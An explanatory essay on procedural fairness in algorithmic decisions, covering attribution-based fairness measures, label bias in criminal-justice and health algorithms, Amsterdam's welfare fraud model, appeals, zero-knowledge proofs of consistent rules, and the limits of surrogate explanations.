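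To examine that arithmetic, they use feature attributions, which divide a single prediction into amounts due to each feature. Suppose a model predicts a 40 per cent risk of reoffending on average, but 70 per cent for one defendant. An attribution divides the 30-point difference between his prior offences and his age. Suppose the model's average prediction is 55 per cent for people with his prior offences and 45 per cent for people of his age. Prior offences then add 15 points if we consider them first, and 25 if we consider them after age. Age adds 5 points if we consider it first, and 15 if we consider it second. SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, averages over the two orders, giving 20 points to prior offences and 10 to age.

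Wang and colleagues' measure compares two groups in four steps:

1. Pick 50 people at random from the first group and find the most similar person in the second group for each. Then do the same starting from the second group, to make 100 pairs.
2. Calculate the attributions for everyone in these pairs.
3. Measure how far the two groups' attributions differ overall.
4. Shuffle the attributions between the groups many times and see how often chance alone produces a difference at least that large. That proportion is the score.

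A score near 1 means the test found no sign that the model weighs features differently for the two groups. Wang and colleagues call a model unfair if its score is 0.05 or less.

They tried the measure on eight real datasets and one artificial one. Models built to be fair, using only features with little connection to the protected trait, scored at least 0.94 on all but one dataset, while models built to be unfair scored almost zero. When they trained an ordinary neural network on the COMPAS data with race included, it scored 0.62 on average, and race did not clearly count for or against either group. Under this measure, including a disputed feature does not by itself make a model unfair.

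The measure can also help developers decide which features to delete. Wang and colleagues tested each feature separately to find those whose attributions differed between groups. In the Adult data, the test identified "sex" and "relationship" in every run, and other features, such as weekly working hours, only in some. Deleting the identified features and retraining the models lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average and made the results more equal. They also tried reducing these features' influence in the existing models, which changed the models' workings less but lowered accuracy more, by 1.8 points.

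The score is a p-value, so it measures how strong the evidence for a difference is, not how large the difference is. A score of 0.6 does not mean that a model is 60 per cent fair. With only a few pairs, the test can miss unfairness, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the scores of unfair models fell as they added more pairs.

The test can also indicate unfairness that isn't there if the people in each pair are not alike. The one fair model with a low score, 0.53, used a German credit dataset with only 1,000 people, of whom 200 were available for matching. Drawing the pairs from all 1,000 raised the same model's score to 0.71. Wang and colleagues recommend drawing the pairs from at least 1,000 people, but a small lender or a rural court might not have that many.

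### The same result for different reasons

A model may approve two loan applicants but rely on different features for each. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, call this hidden procedural bias. They argue that a lender that judges men mainly on their credit scores and women mainly on their employment history breaks American fair-lending law, even if it approves men and women at equal rates.

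Such differences could matter even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose a model counts debt more heavily against one group than against the other. Two applicants with the same finances, one from each group, may both qualify today, but if each borrows another $5,000, the bank might refuse only one of them next year. Equal approval rates now do not guarantee that the bank will treat the two groups equally when their members' circumstances change.

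Popoola and Sheppard match each person with someone from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and similar finances. They compute both people's attributions with integrated gradients, which gradually changes the features of a baseline, such as an average applicant, into those of the real person and adds up how much each feature moves the score along the way. They then compare only the proportions of the two sets of attributions, not their overall size. The result is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if they are exactly opposite.

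Popoola and Sheppard compared their own training method, which penalises differences in reasoning between matched people, with an ordinary neural network and five methods for making results fairer. They used artificial data, the German credit data, the Adult data and American mortgage records from 2024. The clearest example is the mortgage records, where three of the other methods, including ordinary training, produced error rates that differed by less than one percentage point between white and non-white applicants. Yet by their measure, these models gave about half the applicants the same prediction as their match but for different reasons. Their own method reduced that share to 1 per cent, and its gap in error rates was also below one point.

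The German credit results are less convincing. Under three methods for making results fairer, about 90 per cent of people received the same prediction as their match but for different reasons, compared with 68 per cent under ordinary training. Popoola and Sheppard treat this as evidence that fair results can hide unfair reasoning. But the three methods' error rates differed between men and women by 18 to 34 percentage points, so their results were not fair.

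In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) calculate a person's attributions twice, first using one group's average as the baseline and then the other's. Each average covers only people with the same recorded outcome as that person. Popoola and Sheppard interpret a large difference between the two sets of attributions as a sign that the model's reasoning depends on the group.

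Popoola and Sheppard tested seven training methods on the Adult, German credit and COMPAS data and on records from a bank's marketing campaign. Across 140 trained models, the gap in error rates explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in how far the attributions differed. On COMPAS, five methods had the same gap in error rates, 0.023. Four of them had attribution scores between 0.163 and 0.193, where lower is better. The fifth, Popoola and Sheppard's own method, scored 0.034, but it trains models to do well on this measure. The example therefore mainly shows that developers can lower the score without making the error rates less equal.

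The COMPAS models in this study also performed surprisingly well, scoring 0.967 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases. Wang and colleagues' models were right only about 68 per cent of the time on data from the same number of defendants. One of the features in this study may have nearly revealed the outcome the models were predicting. Error rates could then differ only slightly, whichever training method the researchers used.

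A more basic problem is that changing the baseline changes the attributions even if the model gives every feature the same weight for everyone. Suppose an applicant earns $60,000, and the average is $50,000 in one group and $55,000 in the other. Her income is $10,000 above the first baseline but only $5,000 above the second, so the attribution for income is half as large with the second. Popoola and Sheppard warn about this effect in their paper on credit and avoid it by using the same baseline for both people in a pair. A high score on the group measure may therefore mean only that a model relies on features whose averages differ between the groups. That can still help an auditor looking for proxies, but it does not show that the model applies a double standard.

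### Fair weights and fair results

If a model weighs features the same way for both groups, its results may also become more equal. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, tested this on six real datasets and one artificial one. Three of the real datasets originally showed little disparity, so they altered them to make them less equal. During training, they penalised the model whenever its feature attributions for a person differed from those for the most similar person in the other group.

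The average score on their earlier measure rose from 0.16 to 0.92, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions fell from 19 points to 12. On data about law students, it fell from 20 to 6. But more equal treatment inside the model did not always produce more equal results. On the COMPAS data, the fairness score improved from 0.62 to 0.98, while the gap rose from 24 points to 26.

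Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse, using three established methods to equalise the results. The gap between groups shrank, but the procedural fairness scores stayed close to zero, and on the COMPAS and law-school data they got worse. The attributions showed that this was because belonging to the disadvantaged group now counted in a person's favour, which offset the disadvantage that came through other features.

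Wang and colleagues experimented with simpler models in which they could set the weight on the protected trait by hand. As they tilted the weight towards the disadvantaged group, the gap in results shrank and then grew again in the opposite direction. In between, the results were almost equal because two unequal effects cancelled out. An auditor who looked only at the results would find nothing wrong with such a model. Wang and colleagues consider its process unfair, but someone who thinks the tilt makes up for an earlier injustice might disagree.

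### Is equal weighing what fairness requires?

An attribution summarises a model's arithmetic, and different methods summarise it differently. Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper compared SHAP with two other methods and found that they gave almost identical fairness scores. That is reassuring, but the comparison used only logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and so leaves little room for the methods to differ. The 2025 study provides some evidence from more complex models. The researchers trained neural networks using one attribution method and assessed them with another, and the scores still improved. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that SHAP might give different results from the method they used for credit decisions. In their 2026 survey of the field, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, they go further and argue that explanations produced after training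 cannot certify that a model's process is fair.

Even a perfect attribution would not settle whether a model should weigh a feature equally for every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the same feature can predict an outcome better for one group than for another. Suppose a gap in employment is a sign of money trouble for most men in a bank's records, while most women with a gap had taken time off to care for children and repaid their loans as reliably as anyone else. A model that counted the gap equally against everyone would overstate the women's risk. One that counted it less against women would be more accurate and treat them better, but it could be rated unfair on these measures. Wisconsin's separate risk tools for men and women could be rated unfair for the same reason.

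A model can also weigh features equally and still follow an obviously bad process. It could get a perfect score while counting a parent's arrest heavily against every defendant, or while judging everybody by the day of the week. These measures mainly capture consistency, one of the six rules that Leventhal and his colleagues proposed. They do not show whether the features are relevant, the model is accurate, or anyone had the authority to use it.

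Wang and colleagues developed their measure partly to avoid surveying people about which features they think are fair. Such surveys are expensive and may give different answers in different places. But every comparison of similar people requires a decision about what makes them similar. Popoola and Sheppard match people on "financial" features, which they say experts should choose, and they admit that the choice is partly subjective. For the German credit data, their list includes age and number of dependants. If a bank treats a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old differently, a measure that matches people by age won't count that as inconsistent, and someone still has to decide whether the difference is fair.

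## Whether process fairness survives model errors and biased data

A survey about which features are fair to use doesn't need records of what people went on to do, so errors in those records can't affect the answers. But a process fairness measure based on the survey can stay the same while the decisions get worse, so it isn't necessarily safer than outcome fairness when the data are bad. Someone the model got wrong would care more about the stronger claims that a decision can be legitimate despite a mistake, as a verdict can be after a fair trial, and that a fair process will find and correct the mistake.

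### A score that bad records cannot change

Feature-apriori fairness is the share of people who approve of all the features a model uses. It depends only on the list of features and the survey responses, so label bias can't change it.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the people in each of two groups commit another offence within two years. Police catch half of the reoffenders in the first group and 80 per cent of those in the second. The records then show these reoffending rates:

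- first group: 0.30 × 0.5 = 15 per cent
- second group: 0.30 × 0.8 = 24 per cent

A county trains a model on these records using only prior arrests, a feature that 95 per cent of the public accept. If the model's average prediction for each group matches the records, it rates the second group's risk at 24 ÷ 15 = 1.6 times the first group's, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend. The model's process fairness is 0.95. It would still be 0.95 if police caught everyone, or if they fabricated half the arrests, because the score depends only on how many people accept the feature.

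The other two versions of the measure do depend on the records. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues decide whether a feature raises accuracy by comparing a model's predictions with recorded outcomes. Suppose 40 per cent of people accept the use of a defendant's neighbourhood, and 60 per cent would accept it if it made predictions of crime more accurate. If the records show arrests, and neighbourhood helps to predict arrests only because of how areas are policed, a model that uses only this feature will score 0.6. It should score 0.4, because the feature doesn't improve predictions of crime, which was the extra 20 per cent's condition for accepting it.

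Bad labels can also hide a growing disparity. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". The study used deliberately corrupted labels to test programs that mark which pixels in a picture belong to an object. On one set of celebrity photos, raising corruption from 50 to 75 per cent reduced the measured gap in performance between groups from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points. A developer with only the corrupted labels would have thought the program was becoming fairer.

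Nobody has a clean set of labels for crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, instead work out how much hidden reoffending it would take to overturn a finding. They apply this to ProPublica's COMPAS data, assuming for simplicity that the records of Black defendants are complete. For white defendants to have reoffended as often as Black defendants, about 12 per cent of them, or 296 people, must have reoffended without an arrest. We don't know what scores those 296 people had, but we can calculate the two extremes from ProPublica's figures:

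| | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants, if all 296 had higher scores | 4% | 37% |
| White defendants, if all 296 had low scores | 29% | 60% |
| Black defendants | 45% | 28% |

Even in this scenario, Black defendants have more false positives and fewer false negatives. Fogliato and colleagues find that the gap in error rates would usually be larger than the one ProPublica reported. Some critics of ProPublica's analysis had treated the gap as a by-product of different reoffending rates, but if that were the whole explanation, the gap should disappear when the rates are equal.

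The direction of the bias also varies by crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while police arrest Black Americans for drug offences more than twice as often. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one offender and one victim. Police generally arrested white offenders at higher rates than Black offenders for assault and robbery, and at similar rates for murder and rape.

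Much of that difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where more offenders were Black. Police there may put less effort into solving less serious attacks on Black victims, or residents with long experience of over-policing may be less willing to help the police. Either way, a county can't correct its labels by dividing everyone's risk by 1.6, because the correction might need to go in opposite directions for drugs and robbery.

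### When leaving out a feature helps

Label bias provides an argument for restricting inputs that doesn't depend on public approval. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding information can make a model worse when the label is only a proxy for what officials care about, contrary to what developers often assume.

Suppose two men each have three prior arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer crimes to be arrested three times there, so he has probably committed fewer than the other man. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, he is also less likely to commit another, but he is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will therefore use his address to raise his risk score, when the address should lower the score.

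The general rule is to compare people who are alike on all the other features. If the disputed feature goes with more recorded offences but fewer actual ones, or the reverse, leaving it out will usually improve predictions of actual offences. (The proof assumes that the prediction changes in a straight line with the feature.)

The two groups in the earlier example show how much this can help. Suppose they are the same size and live in different neighbourhoods. In each group, the same 30 per cent of people offend in both periods, and an offender's chance of arrest in each period is again 50 per cent in one group and 80 per cent in the other. A model that uses each person's neighbourhood and whether they have a prior arrest predicts average risks of 15 and 24 per cent, a ratio of 1.6. Without the neighbourhood, the averages are about 17 and 22 per cent, a ratio of about 1.3. Some distortion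 remains because prior arrests also reflect the unequal chance of arrest.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that a model trained on biased ratings of applications picks up the bias only to the extent that its inputs reveal which group an applicant belongs to. Suppose reviewers rate men one point too high compared with women, and two versions of an application differ only in that the second reads like a woman's. If the model would put the chance that the applicant is a man at 70 per cent from the first version and 30 per cent from the second, the bias adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points to the first version's score relative to the second's. If the inputs revealed nothing about sex, the bias would add no difference.

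This is a better reason to care about inputs than a popularity score, and the two can conflict. People in the 2016 survey considered prior offences the fairest feature. But a criminal record contains only the offences that came to official attention, so it can carry the bias of past policing into a model that almost everyone approves of.

Developers also need to know how a feature relates to actual offending, which they can't observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, but had to simulate who went on to offend. Leaving out location improved the predictions when they assumed people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same record. It made the predictions worse when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. They couldn't tell from the arrest records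 which assumption was true.

### Mistakes with a pattern

A court that convicts an innocent man after a fair trial still had the right to try him. Something similar must be true of any legitimate institution, since all of them make mistakes. If a county's risk score misjudges a defendant, did the county still have the right to judge him by it?

Rawls blamed such miscarriages of justice on unlucky circumstances, with nobody at fault. That describes a witness who honestly mistakes one stranger for another, but not the county in the example, which overstates the second group's risk for a persistent reason, so its errors won't even out over more cases.

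Whether a fair procedure can justify decisions based on biased data depends largely on what officials know. Before anyone has reason to suspect the arrest records, the comparison with a trial is fairly good. Once an audit shows that the score overstates one group's risk, officials who keep using it are choosing to do so, and they can be at fault for each later mistake even if nobody intended the first. Officials who never check for bias are harder to excuse than those who check and miss it, because they chose to avoid the evidence.

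The county might still have the authority to decide bail, but it loses the right to use this score to do so. Similarly, holding a fair trial does not entitle a court to keep using a forensic test after learning that the test implicates innocent people from one group more often than from another.

### Which cases are alike?

Some philosophers would reject the comparison with a fair trial. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that many algorithmic decisions are procedurally unjust even when the predictions are right. They start from the old principle that a just procedure treats like cases alike and different cases differently.

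Their example is a mortgage lender whose algorithm accurately predicts who will default and gives the same answer to people with the same credit risk, whatever their race or sex. A single mother applies. She has gaps in her employment because she couldn't find reliable, affordable childcare. A couple apply from a district where racist policies once kept residents from getting loans, and where there are still underfunded schools and a polluting highway. Another applicant has the same credit risk but has suffered no comparable disadvantage. The algorithm treats them all alike, and the lender will probably turn them all down.

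Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think these cases differ because injustice helps explain why the mother and the couple are risky borrowers. The algorithm can't detect this difference. Injustice affects both the features it uses, such as an address, and the risk it predicts, so its predictions will stay accurate as long as the injustice lasts. More accurate records would not answer the objection, because the records may already be correct.

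Deleting race from the data wouldn't remove the effects of past discrimination. Districts that lenders once avoided now have more pavement and fewer trees, which makes them hotter, so even a neighbourhood's average temperature carries information about that discrimination. Deleting race would also make it harder to tell how much past discrimination had affected a decision.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want more information about disadvantage, and they want people to think before acting on a prediction. In their view, a loan officer shouldn't conclude that an applicant deserves a refusal merely because a computer rated him a high risk. She should consider other options, such as a different interest rate, and how a refusal would affect him. If she is reasonably sure that injustice has made his case different, she should offer easier terms. If she is unsure, she should give him the benefit of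 the doubt while she finds out more.

The applicant without those disadvantages might object that he has to pay more than someone with the same risk. The single mother might be worse off with a loan she can't repay. A bank could also argue that repairing historical injustice is the government's job, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that changing laws and institutions may often be better than changing an algorithm.

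Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach defend the delays their proposal would cause by arguing that decision-makers are more likely to have biases that match existing injustice than biases that oppose it. That is a good reason not to rush, but it is also a reason to worry about giving decision-makers such as loan officers more discretion, especially since Esthappan found that judges used risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

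The argument also rules out the idea that a fair process could make a decision legitimate whatever the result. To know which applicants are alike, the bank needs a view about which disadvantages are unjust and what it owes people because of them. It therefore has to decide what a just result would take into account before it can establish that its procedure is fair. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach are comfortable with this, and allow that someone could accept their recommendations without calling them procedural.

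### Two models that disagree about one person

Sometimes no amount of testing can show which of two models is right about a particular applicant. Suppose a bank tests two models on the same 1,000 past borrowers, and each classifies 800 correctly. The models agree on 900 borrowers and disagree on the other 100. Because the question is yes-or-no, exactly one model is right in each disagreement, and because their totals are equal, each is right in 50 of those cases. If the models disagree about a new applicant, whether that person gets a loan depends on which model the bank uses, and the accuracy figures give the bank no reason to prefer either.

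The bank might compare this to a lottery, where a fair draw is enough to make the result fair. If the bank tossed a coin to choose between its models, each of those applicants would have had an even chance of getting the model that favoured her.

But a lottery is appropriate when people have equally good claims to something scarce. Whether the applicant would repay is a matter of fact, and the bank may be able to learn more about it. It could ask her for more documents or have an employee review the 100 disputed cases. Using a lottery before doing that would be lazy, even if the lottery were fair.

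The bank may not have chosen between the models at random. If it chose the one that cost less to run, the applicant was refused because the bank wanted to save money on computing. One model may also concentrate its mistakes in a minority group while the other spreads them out, and the bank would miss this if it only checked that both made the same number of mistakes.

A shared model can also lead several lenders to reject the same person. If five banks each tossed their own coin, an applicant would have a 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97 per cent chance of at least one approval. If all five used the same model, one toss would decide all five applications, and the chance would fall to 50 per cent. The comparison with a lottery works best when the available evidence can't settle the decision, the choice between models is random, and losing once doesn't mean losing everywhere.

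### How much appeals correct

Perhaps the errors matter less if people can get them corrected. Suppose a welfare agency wrongly refuses 800 people. If 10 per cent of them appeal and 90 per cent of those appeals succeed, the result is

- appeals: 800 × 0.10 = 80
- corrected refusals: 80 × 0.90 = 72
- wrong refusals that remain: 800 − 72 = 728

Although the appeals body is excellent, 91 per cent of the mistakes go uncorrected. A perfect one would correct only eight more. To correct half the mistakes at the same success rate, the agency would need about 444 of the 800 people, or 56 per cent, to appeal. The appeal figures in *Mathews v. Eldridge* also left out people who gave up.

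Appeals can even introduce a disparity where the agency's mistakes fell equally on two groups. If 400 of the 800 people come from each group, and 15 per cent appeal in one but only 5 per cent in the other, 346 wrong refusals remain in the first group and 382 in the second. Appeals also do little to correct wrongly granted benefits, because the people who receive them hardly ever appeal.

An appeal usually concerns only one of the thousands of cases a bad rule can produce. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income over every fortnight, so it was bound to be wrong about many people with irregular earnings. If a fruit picker had used her payslips to persuade an official to cancel her debt, the system could still have sent the same false demand to other fruit pickers. It took a 2019 test case in Australia's Federal Court to establish that the government had no right to apply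 the rule.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned. An algorithm played a leading role, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an investigation by the non-profit news organisation Lighthouse Reports. Whatever chances those families had to object, the errors spread very widely before the country dealt with them.

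### An error that patients could not see

People can't appeal a decision if they don't know it was made. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

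The cause was the label the program predicted, which was the cost of a patient's care. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, who had better access to care. A patient whom the program passed over might never have learned that it had assessed her. Even if she had seen the complete list of features and approved of them all, she wouldn't have learned from it that the program was predicting costs instead of illness. None of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' three measures covers the choice of label, although a survey could easily ask people whether cost is a fair thing to predict.

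Researchers found the error by comparing the scores with the patients' health. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that the manufacturer then confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. An instrumentalist could fairly say that checking the results led to a correction that no patient's complaint was likely to bring about. A defender of openness could reply that this check required access to the scores and health records.

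Changing the inputs would also have helped. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalysed this case using artificial data that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They kept cost as the label but left out past spending, race, sex and age, reducing the features from 150 to 128. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients. A blanket rule for or against using such features would get one of the two cases wrong, because leaving out sex made COMPAS less accurate about women, while leaving out personal characteristics along with past spending made this model more accurate about need.

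### Amsterdam's attempt to do everything right

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a more demanding test of process fairness than Robodebt, because the city tried hard to be fair. The model scored welfare applications to decide which ones needed investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

The project took about five years and cost hundreds of thousands of euros. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city hired consultants, spoke to academics, tested repeatedly for bias and asked a council of welfare recipients for their views. It chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. The public could read in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model used 15 pieces of data and had learned from past cases, and that an employee would check its results. When journalists asked for the code, the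 city handed it over immediately. Rotterdam, by contrast, admitted that it had never tested whether its fraud model singled out vulnerable groups.

None of the 15 features was an applicant's sex or ethnic background. But the labels came from earlier investigations, and the city admitted that they were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could have learned to do the same. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

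| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against foreigners, and the last suggests bias against Dutch citizens. The city decided to equalise the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, but it is about results, and the openness of the process didn't determine it.

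To reduce the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whom caseworkers had thought worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whom they hadn't. It gave less weight to Western applicants whom caseworkers hadn't thought worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whom they had. On the test data, the reweighting almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups, but the gap between full-time parents and others grew.

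Then the city tried the new version on all incoming applications between June and August 2023. The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly better at finding problems than those caseworkers had started.

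The model flagged too many people because caseworkers had marked more than half of the cases in the training data as worth investigating, while the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients. A higher threshold could have fixed this. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The figures for wrongful flags depend on investigators' judgments, so the measured bias may be wrong if investigators treated Dutch and foreign applicants differently.

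The city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and according to Lighthouse Reports the whole project ended in autumn 2024. Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such programs can ever be fair. The case doesn't settle that question, since a different label or a better threshold might have worked, but it shows that consultation, openness and careful testing don't guarantee a fair model.

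Yet Amsterdam's process, unlike Robodebt's, did correct the error. The city measured its own mistakes and stopped using the system within months, without waiting for a court to intervene. Political pressure was also growing by then, so the test results may not have been the only reason it stopped.

An appeal would have done little for the people whom the model wrongly flagged. Investigators could ask for their bank statements, call them in for meetings and visit their homes, and clearing them afterwards wouldn't undo that intrusion. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, makes a related point in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, a 2026 interview with Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's newspaper. She says you can only really establish discrimination once it has happened, and suggests it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

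Amsterdam could probably have learned the same lesson with less harm to applicants. When it tested the first version, investigators rechecked the flagged applications without any consequences for the people concerned. The city could have tested the revised version the same way on new applications. The council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the project, but its role was only advisory, so it could not insist on another trial.

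## Whether disclosure shows how a decision was really made

Amsterdam handed over the code of its welfare model as soon as journalists asked for it, but an applicant the model flagged would probably have preferred to know why. Some kinds of openness are far more useful to experts than to the person whose case it is. An agency might also be open about its system in general and still give someone a false account of how it decided her case.

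### What an agency can disclose

Suppose a city uses a predictive model to decide who gets a housing allowance, and it turns a woman down. The city could disclose any of the following:

- The existence of the model. This won't tell her what went wrong, but she can't ask about a system she has never heard of. Many of the patients in Obermeyer's study were probably in that position.
- The code. A trained model's weights are often in a separate file, so she could read every line without learning how much her income counted.
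- The training data. A researcher could search these for label bias, but the woman would learn little from 10,000 strangers' files, even if privacy law let her see them.
- The features. If she can also see her own entries, she can correct a mistake, such as a salary from a job she has lost. Eric Loomis could do this, but he couldn't find out how much each answer counted.
- The reason for the decision. This helps her most, because it gives her something to dispute, or something to change before she applies again.

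Code and data can still help her even if she never sees them, because journalists or researchers may use them to find a fault that affects thousands of people.

The information people need also depends on their rights. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski on this. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, while someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the decision-maker used. Lazar's publicity requirement calls for a description of the rule, since citizens can't hold officials to a rule they don't know.

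Disclosure can fail because a company refuses to reveal its model, or because it reveals a model that nobody can follow. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) calls these proprietary opacity and complexity opacity. Abiri thinks the two have much the same effect on the public, but they need different remedies. A court can order a company to hand over a formula, but that won't make a neural network easy to understand.

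### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

An agency can keep its rule secret and still prove that it applied the same rule to everybody. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), by Joshua Kroll and a group of lawyers and computer scientists, explains how. Secrecy is sometimes reasonable, because tax cheats who knew exactly how the authorities choose whom to audit could arrange their returns to avoid it. Kroll and colleagues therefore looked for an option between full disclosure and asking people to trust the agency.

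Their method uses two tools from cryptography. One is a commitment, which works like a document in a sealed envelope that the agency leaves with the public. Nobody can read the document, but the agency can't replace it with another.

The other is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. She puts them behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them to you and asks whether she did. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (½)²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers she has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which one is red.

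A simplified version of the method has five steps:

1. Before it decides any cases, the agency fixes its rule R, picks a long random number k, and publishes c = H(R, k). H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly work back from c to R, or find another rule that gives the same c.
2. When a woman applies, the agency commits to her data x in the same way. It publishes d = H(x, m), where m is another random number, and gives her x and m so that she can check d herself.
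3. The agency applies the rule and tells her the result, y = R(x).
4. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that it knows values of R, k, x and m for which H(R, k) = c, H(x, m) = d and R(x) = y.
5. She, or anyone helping her, runs a program that checks the proof. If the agency had used a different rule for her, it could not feasibly have produced a proof that passes.

If the rule involves chance, as a lottery does, the agency must also commit to its random numbers in a way it can't manipulate. Otherwise it could keep drawing until it got the winner it wanted.

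The proofs can form a log that the public can check. According to *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk about such a protocol, this log immediately assures people that all the decisions came from the same policy, and keeps evidence for later review. If a court orders the agency years later to reveal its rule, the agency has to produce the one it used, because a more defensible rule would not match c.

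The rule may still be unjust. Australia's Robodebt scheme could have passed this test, since it applied the same averaging rule to everyone. A rule can even include favouritism. If the agency writes a rule that gives the mayor's relatives ten extra points and then publishes c, every proof will pass, because the agency did apply that rule to all applicants.

The proof also can't show that the data are true. An agency could commit to a record of an arrest that never happened, and the applicant would have to notice it and complain. The proof can't show that officials followed the result either, and the judges Esthappan interviewed often didn't follow the risk scores.

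Kroll and colleagues present procedural regularity as a basis for investigating other questions, such as whether a system discriminates or complies with the law. For example, an auditor could ask the agency to prove that changing only an applicant's surname never changes the result. That proof would help check whether the rule singles out the mayor's relatives, although the rule could still identify them by their addresses.

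Northpointe could in principle have used such a proof to show that Loomis's score came from the same formula as everyone else's, without revealing the formula. That would have ruled out one possible injustice, but Loomis still couldn't have challenged the formula's weights.

Most human decision-makers can't offer even this limited assurance. Nobody can prove, for example, that a judge applied the same standard on different days. An LSE blog post argues that a computer system's decisions can be much easier to review than those of a team of bureaucrats, because reviewers can inspect the workings of a program.

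### Proofs for trained models

With a predictive model, people may also want to know where the rule came from. An agency could commit to its training data as well, then prove that a stated training procedure produced the rule R from those data. This would stop the agency from secretly adjusting the weights afterwards. But the proof would still pass if the data were full of label bias.

These proofs take a lot of computation because they have to cover every step of the calculation. A logistic regression model with 20 features needs only 20 multiplications to weigh the features for one person. Training it with 100 passes through 10,000 files needs at least 20 × 10,000 × 100 = 20 million multiplications. A simple neural network with ten million weights needs about ten million multiplications for a single decision, not counting its training.

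The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a project that produced zero-knowledge proofs of training for logistic regression. Its main aim was to reduce the extra computing the model's owner must do. In some modern systems the proofs are short and quick to check, so the owner does most of the computing, which seems fair when the owner asks for secrecy. The researchers call their work a first step and say they still need to reduce the computing further and extend the method to more complex models.

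For a simple risk score, the resources needed to prove regularity are therefore a weak excuse for refusing to do so. The agency could also avoid using those resources by publishing the rule, and it probably should if people can't game the features. For example, a defendant can't change how many times police have already arrested him.

### When an explanation describes something else

A proof of regularity doesn't show why the city refused the woman, so she still needs an explanation. That explanation may be inaccurate because it has to simplify the model, or because someone wants to hide what the model does.

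Suppose a bank explains a complex model by describing a simpler one that imitates it, and the two agree on 95 per cent of applications. If the bank decides 20,000 applications a year, the simpler model would decide 1,000 of them differently, and the bank would give those applicants reasons for a decision it didn't make.

Some of the other 19,000 explanations may also be wrong, since two models can reach the same answer for different reasons. The complex model might refuse a man because of his postcode, while the simple one refuses him because of his low savings. If the bank tells him his savings were too low, he may spend two years building them up and be refused again. He would have been better off with no explanation, because he might have spent those years looking for another lender.

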